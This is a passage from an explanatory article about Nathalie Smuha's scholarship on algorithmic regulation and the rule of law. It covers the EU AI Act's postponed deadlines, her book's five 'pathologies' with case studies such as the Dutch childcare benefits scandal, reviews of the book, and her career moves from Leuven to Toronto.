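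The chapter offers only suggestive evidence against self-assessment. It cites a study by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan, who found that toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, where independent bodies test them. But recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look for dangerous toys. The PIP scandal, which the chapter discusses again, complicates the 2021 paper's proposal for more independent checks. An independent German body had certified the implants, but it audited the company's quality management and was not required to inspect the implants themselves. An independent check of an AI system would have the same weakness if it covered only the paperwork.

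### The Act in late 2026

Smuha and Yeung expected the first evidence of the Act's effectiveness at the end of 2026, but the EU has since postponed its most important part. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for high-risk systems in the eight listed fields, such as policing, employment and public benefits, will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI in products that already had their own safety rules, such as toys and medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties for the eight fields have not changed in substance.

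Other parts of the Act already apply. The original bans took effect in February 2025, and since 2 August 2026 companies have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (2026) explains that the amendment also simplified some obligations for smaller organisations and added restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

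Unlike critics who think the Act is too weak, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo also argues that the amendment made mostly cosmetic changes and gave the EU more time. The delay makes the disagreement harder to settle. Public bodies do not yet have to carry out the fundamental rights assessments, so evidence on whether these protect anyone is unlikely before 2028.

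## The book on algorithmic rule by law, posts abroad and the move to Toronto

Smuha defended her doctoral thesis in law, *The Algorithmic Leviathan and the Rule of Law*, in December 2022. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who pictured the state as a giant. Smuha's giant is a government that grows more powerful as it hands decisions to software. She uses the same image in *Aligning Algorithmic Regulation and the Rule of Law*, part of the introduction to the book based on the thesis. Cambridge University Press published the book, *Algorithmic Rule By Law*, online on 14 December 2024 and in print in 2025. It is free to read online.

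The research connects public authorities' growing reliance on algorithms with the weakening of the rule of law in several EU countries, two developments that, in Smuha's view, scholars had mostly studied separately. Algorithmic regulation is her term for public authorities' use of algorithmic systems to apply and enforce the law, for example to decide who gets a benefit or a residence permit. It covers simple programs with hand-written rules as well as AI, because experts disagree about where AI begins.

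### From legal text to code

Smuha (2024) argues in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, the book's central chapter, that applying a law takes judgement. Belgian law, for example, lets migrants already in the country apply for a residence permit if "exceptional circumstances" justify it. Lawmakers left the phrase open so that officials could deal with situations nobody had foreseen.

If an authority automated these decisions, someone would have to decide in advance which circumstances count as exceptional and which data would reveal them. In a program with hand-written rules, the developers make those choices explicitly. A system that learns from past cases finds its own patterns, but the developers still choose the cases and what the system should optimise. Either way, an applicant whose situation nobody thought of may well be refused.

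Smuha sees a warning in a 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. German authorities had refused protection to people fleeing an armed conflict because there were too few casualties relative to the area's population. The Court held that authorities could not systematically refuse people on the basis of a single number. The case involved no software, but Smuha fears that automation would make such shortcuts normal, and that a system using many numbers would look more objective than it is.

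Smuha argues that developers can program more exceptions but can never list them all. She quotes the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who wrote that lawmakers cannot know every combination of circumstances the future may bring. This part of her argument has aged the most, because she describes code as rigid, while a language model can read an applicant's letter and respond to circumstances that no programmer listed. She does foresee the opposite problem with systems that learn from data, which can be so adaptable that people cannot predict how an authority will treat them. Whoever trains and instructs a language model also still makes choices that apply to every applicant at once.

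Smuha then argues that a coder's mistake can affect everyone in the system, whereas officials who misread a rule affect only the cases they handle. A software flaw at the Swedish Public Employment Service wrongly stopped benefits for about 70,000 unemployed people. In Idaho, a program that set care budgets for disabled adults cut some budgets by $8,095 if the person had an additional neurological impairment, when one would expect an increase. The flaw came to light after people whose budgets had shrunk went to court.

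Outsiders often have no way to check such systems. Elise Degrave, a Belgian law professor specialising in public information law, tried many times to get documents about OASIS, which profiles Belgians to detect social security fraud. One reason given for refusing her was that a document could be a "source of misunderstanding".

Smuha accepts that a central program can treat like cases alike and make it harder for a corrupt official to bend the rules. But these benefits aren't guaranteed. Poland introduced a system for profiling unemployed people partly because local labour offices had assessed them inconsistently. The Polish NGO Panoptykon found that results still varied strongly between offices, in part because busy officials explained the questions in different ways and applicants understood them differently.

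### The five pathologies

Smuha warns of "algorithmic rule by law", in which an authority appears to apply the law efficiently while people lose the protection it should give them. She avoids the phrase "rule by algorithms" because the people who design and use the systems hold the power. Smuha (2026) divides the danger into five "pathologies" in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, a summary for the blog of the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*.

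The *primacy of techno-rationality* means that authorities treat applying the law as a calculation and put efficiency ahead of justice. The UK's Universal Credit system calculates benefits monthly but does not account for how often employers pay their staff, so it overestimates some people's earnings in one month and underestimates them in another. Some claimants had to rely on food banks or go into debt.

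Under the *supremacy of coders*, the technical experts who design the systems, whom Smuha calls coders for short, take over decisions that belong to officials. Officials are trained to weigh public interests and work under a politician who answers for them. Coders don't necessarily have that training or the same professional duties, and many work for private companies. Officials remain formally responsible, though they may not know what the coders decided.

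The *automation of legalism* occurs when a system strictly applies the letter of the law and officials cannot easily correct it. Indiana automated its checks on welfare applications, and the rules treated any slip, such as missing a caseworker's phone call, as a refusal to cooperate. The applicant then lost the benefit, and caseworkers could do little about it. Such automation removes an official's freedom to soften a rule when it would lead to injustice, which Smuha calls the "little goodness", a phrase she borrows from Levinas.

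The *deficit of accountability* follows from secrecy. Poland's tax authority uses a system called STIR to flag suspicious bank activity, and can then freeze a company's accounts. Several companies went to court but could not challenge the system itself, because they did not know how it worked. Anyone who discloses its algorithms or risk indicators without permission faces up to five years in prison. Even when a company wins, the court usually overturns only the decision in that case, and the system continues to produce others.

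*Systemic vulnerability* comes from the technical infrastructure, which outlasts the government that built it. US immigration officials used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release migrants. After Donald Trump first became president, their agency removed "release" as an option. After the 2016 terrorist attacks, Belgium installed number-plate cameras to catch terrorists and other criminals, and later used them to find drivers who owed taxes or alimony.

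Smuha admits that techno-rationality and legalism are old faults of bureaucracy. Software makes them faster and more widespread, and it lets a few people change how an authority treats a whole population without anyone noticing. She relates this to "constitutional retrogression", Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg's term for legal changes that look harmless one by one but together weaken a democracy.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

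Smuha returns several times to the Dutch childcare allowance scandal. The tax authority paid parents an advance on their allowance with very few checks, and later worked out how much they should have received. It became much stricter after it emerged in 2013 that criminals had defrauded the state of social aid payments for years.

The law said that parents owed "the entire amount of the recovery" if a review showed that they had received too much. The authority took an "all or nothing" approach. Parents who could not prove their own contribution or the hours of care had to repay the allowance for the whole year, even if they had acted in good faith. For example, a mother who had received €9,000 but could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own would have owed the full €9,000.

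The authority also used an algorithmic system, which let it investigate and target people on a much larger scale. About 15 per cent of parents received demands for repayment. Many families got into serious financial trouble, and some parents lost their children because they could no longer afford to look after them.

A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the administrative justice system had failed to protect people's rights and had helped sustain the "ruthless application" of the law. In 2021 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, criticised the tax authority for refusing to consider whether its demands were proportionate. In the example above, this would have meant weighing the missing proof of €300 against what a debt of €9,000 would do to the family. The Commission also regretted that the courts had not applied a proportionality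 test.

One could object that the policy, not the software, caused the injustice. Officials chose the all-or-nothing approach, and judges let it stand for years. An authority using only paper files could have ruined families in the same way. Smuha largely accepts this, but replies that the software "scaled" a policy that was already legalistic. It made the policy cheaper to enforce, and its secrecy made the problem harder to spot.

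The reply is sound, because a harsh rule does more damage when it reaches more people. How much more is unclear, since the 15 per cent figure does not separate parents the system singled out from those officials would have investigated anyway. The scandal is also weak evidence for the supremacy of coders, because officials made the crucial choice. Idaho and Indiana are better examples, since the way the rules were built into the systems determined what people received.

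Both causes matter for the remedy. The all-or-nothing approach would have remained without the software, and even under a fairer policy the authority would still have had a system for selecting people that, as Smuha notes, may have been discriminatory.

Smuha treats the Dutch case as negligence, but she also warns of governments deliberately using algorithms to push through illiberal policies. Her examples are the US Department of Government Efficiency, which used algorithmic systems to cancel research grants related to equity and diversity, and Hungary's plan to monitor Pride gatherings with facial recognition.

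### Gaps in EU law and proposed remedies

Smuha finds that EU law offers too little protection against this threat. In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of the book, Smuha (2024) reviews the EU's tools for defending the rule of law and its rules on technology. The EU can suspend the voting rights of a member state that seriously and persistently violates its values, but this comes too late to prevent the harm. EU data protection law gives individuals important rights but does not cover all the risks. The AI Act introduces checks before a system goes into use, but it imposes largely the same obligations on public authorities and companies, and so does not account for the special power authorities have over people.

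The EU helps pay for the infrastructure that member states need to automate their public services. Smuha concludes that the EU's digital policy and its rule-of-law policy seem to pursue "fundamentally antagonistic ends".

She wants someone to scrutinise the coders' choices before an authority uses a system, and the public to have a say in whether to automate at all. She argues that public interest groups should be able to go to court without showing that anyone suffered individual harm, an idea she had developed in her work on societal harm. She also wants systems to have some "friction", so that officials stop and think before following a recommendation.

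The book does not work out these proposals in detail. Friction may be the hardest one to get governments to accept, since they often buy such systems to save officials' time.

### Reviews and the ICON•S Book Prize

The Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a think tank close to Europe's social democratic parties, published a favourable review of the book in March 2026, with no criticism of its argument. The reviewer called the thesis "compelling and sobering" and stressed that this kind of erosion can happen even in countries with high scores for democracy, such as the Netherlands. The reviewer thought the book especially relevant to social democrats, who want strong public institutions and increasingly hear that these institutions need digitalisation.

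Ola Al Khatib, a doctoral candidate at Utrecht University, reviewed the book in the *Review of European Administrative Law* (2025). Cambridge University Press quotes Al Khatib as calling it a "page turner" that is not only for experts on both public law and technology regulation. Publishers choose the praise they print, so the review may include reservations that the quotation leaves out.

The book is most open to criticism for its choice of evidence. Smuha acknowledges that she deliberately picked cases in which algorithms put the rule of law at risk. The cases show that the harm can happen, which is all she claims, but not how often it happens or whether officials would do better without software. A government considering automation needs that comparison, because overworked officials also make mistakes and treat similar people differently.

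The book was one of five nominees for the 2026 Book Prize of ICON•S, the International Society of Public Law. Rohit De and Ornit Shani won with *Assembling India's Constitution*, according to ICON•S's *Book Prize*, which lists no special mention for that year.

### From Leuven to Toronto

Smuha turned the thesis into a book during a period in which she held several posts, often at the same time. The University of Toronto gives these dates:

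| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2025 | KU Leuven | Postdoctoral fellow, with FWO funding |
| 2023–2025 | KU Leuven | Assistant professor, part-time |
| 2023 | University of Chicago | Visiting postdoctoral fellow |
| 2023–2024 | New York University (NYU) | Emile Noël Fellow |
| 2024–2025 | NYU | Adjunct professor |
| 2025 | Columbia Law School | Lecturer in law |
| 2025 | University of Oxford | Visiting fellow, Institute for Ethics in AI |
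| Since August 2025 | University of Toronto | Assistant professor, full-time |

At Leuven she was the academic coordinator of a summer school on the law, ethics and policy of AI. She also edited *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is free to read online and includes her chapter with Yeung on the AI Act.

The public profiles don't describe what Smuha worked on in Chicago. Her project as an Emile Noël Fellow at NYU, "Judging Algorithmic Judges", extended the book's argument from public authorities to courts. In the book, courts are one of the main checks on a government that uses algorithms. Smuha set out to study what happens when judges rely on algorithms themselves.

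She acknowledged that such systems could make courts more efficient. But they may compromise the independence of judges if a private company or the government develops them without proper oversight, according to the Jean Monnet Program's project description. For instance, a justice ministry that supplied software for recommending sentences could influence judges in cases the state had brought. Smuha planned to look for gaps in existing legislation and for safeguards to fill them.

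Smuha then taught at NYU, though the profiles don't name the course. She taught "The Emerging Law of Artificial Intelligence" at Columbia Law School. She presented the book in Oxford on 13 March 2025 and argued that EU legislators had failed to take the threat of algorithmic rule by law into account in the AI Act, according to the University of Oxford's *The Threat of Algorithmic Rule by Law* (2025).

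In Toronto, according to Jackman Law, she teaches constitutional law, how AI affects the rule of law, and the law and ethics of AI.

### Public interventions

Smuha has also addressed audiences outside universities. In 2023 she co-wrote an open letter on manipulative chatbots. While still at Leuven, she discussed the book in Brussels with Sue Anne Teo, a researcher at the think tank CEPS, and Nele Roekens, who chaired a working group on AI for Europe's national human rights institutions. In *Algorithmic threats to democracy and the rule of law*, CEPS announced that the event was free and open to the public. In October 2025 she published a post on generative AI in education and democracy, a subject in which she already had some background as a member of a UNESCO expert group on AI and the future of learning.

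On 11 May 2026 Smuha spoke about regulating AI at the Ivey Telecom Workshop. In her slides, *AI Governance*, Smuha (2026) lists three common objections: that regulators don't understand the technology, that law cannot keep up with it, and that law stifles innovation. She also describes the difficulties lawmakers face in regulating AI without an agreed definition of it and in deciding whether to check systems in advance or act once something has gone wrong.

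On one slide, Smuha asks whether vague wording in a law is "a bug" or "a feature". The book suggests it is often a feature, because it lets officials and courts adapt a rule to an unusual case. She concluded that trade-offs are inevitable and that each jurisdiction has to make its own, but that "not choosing is also a choice". She added that law cannot solve everything and governments can abuse it.
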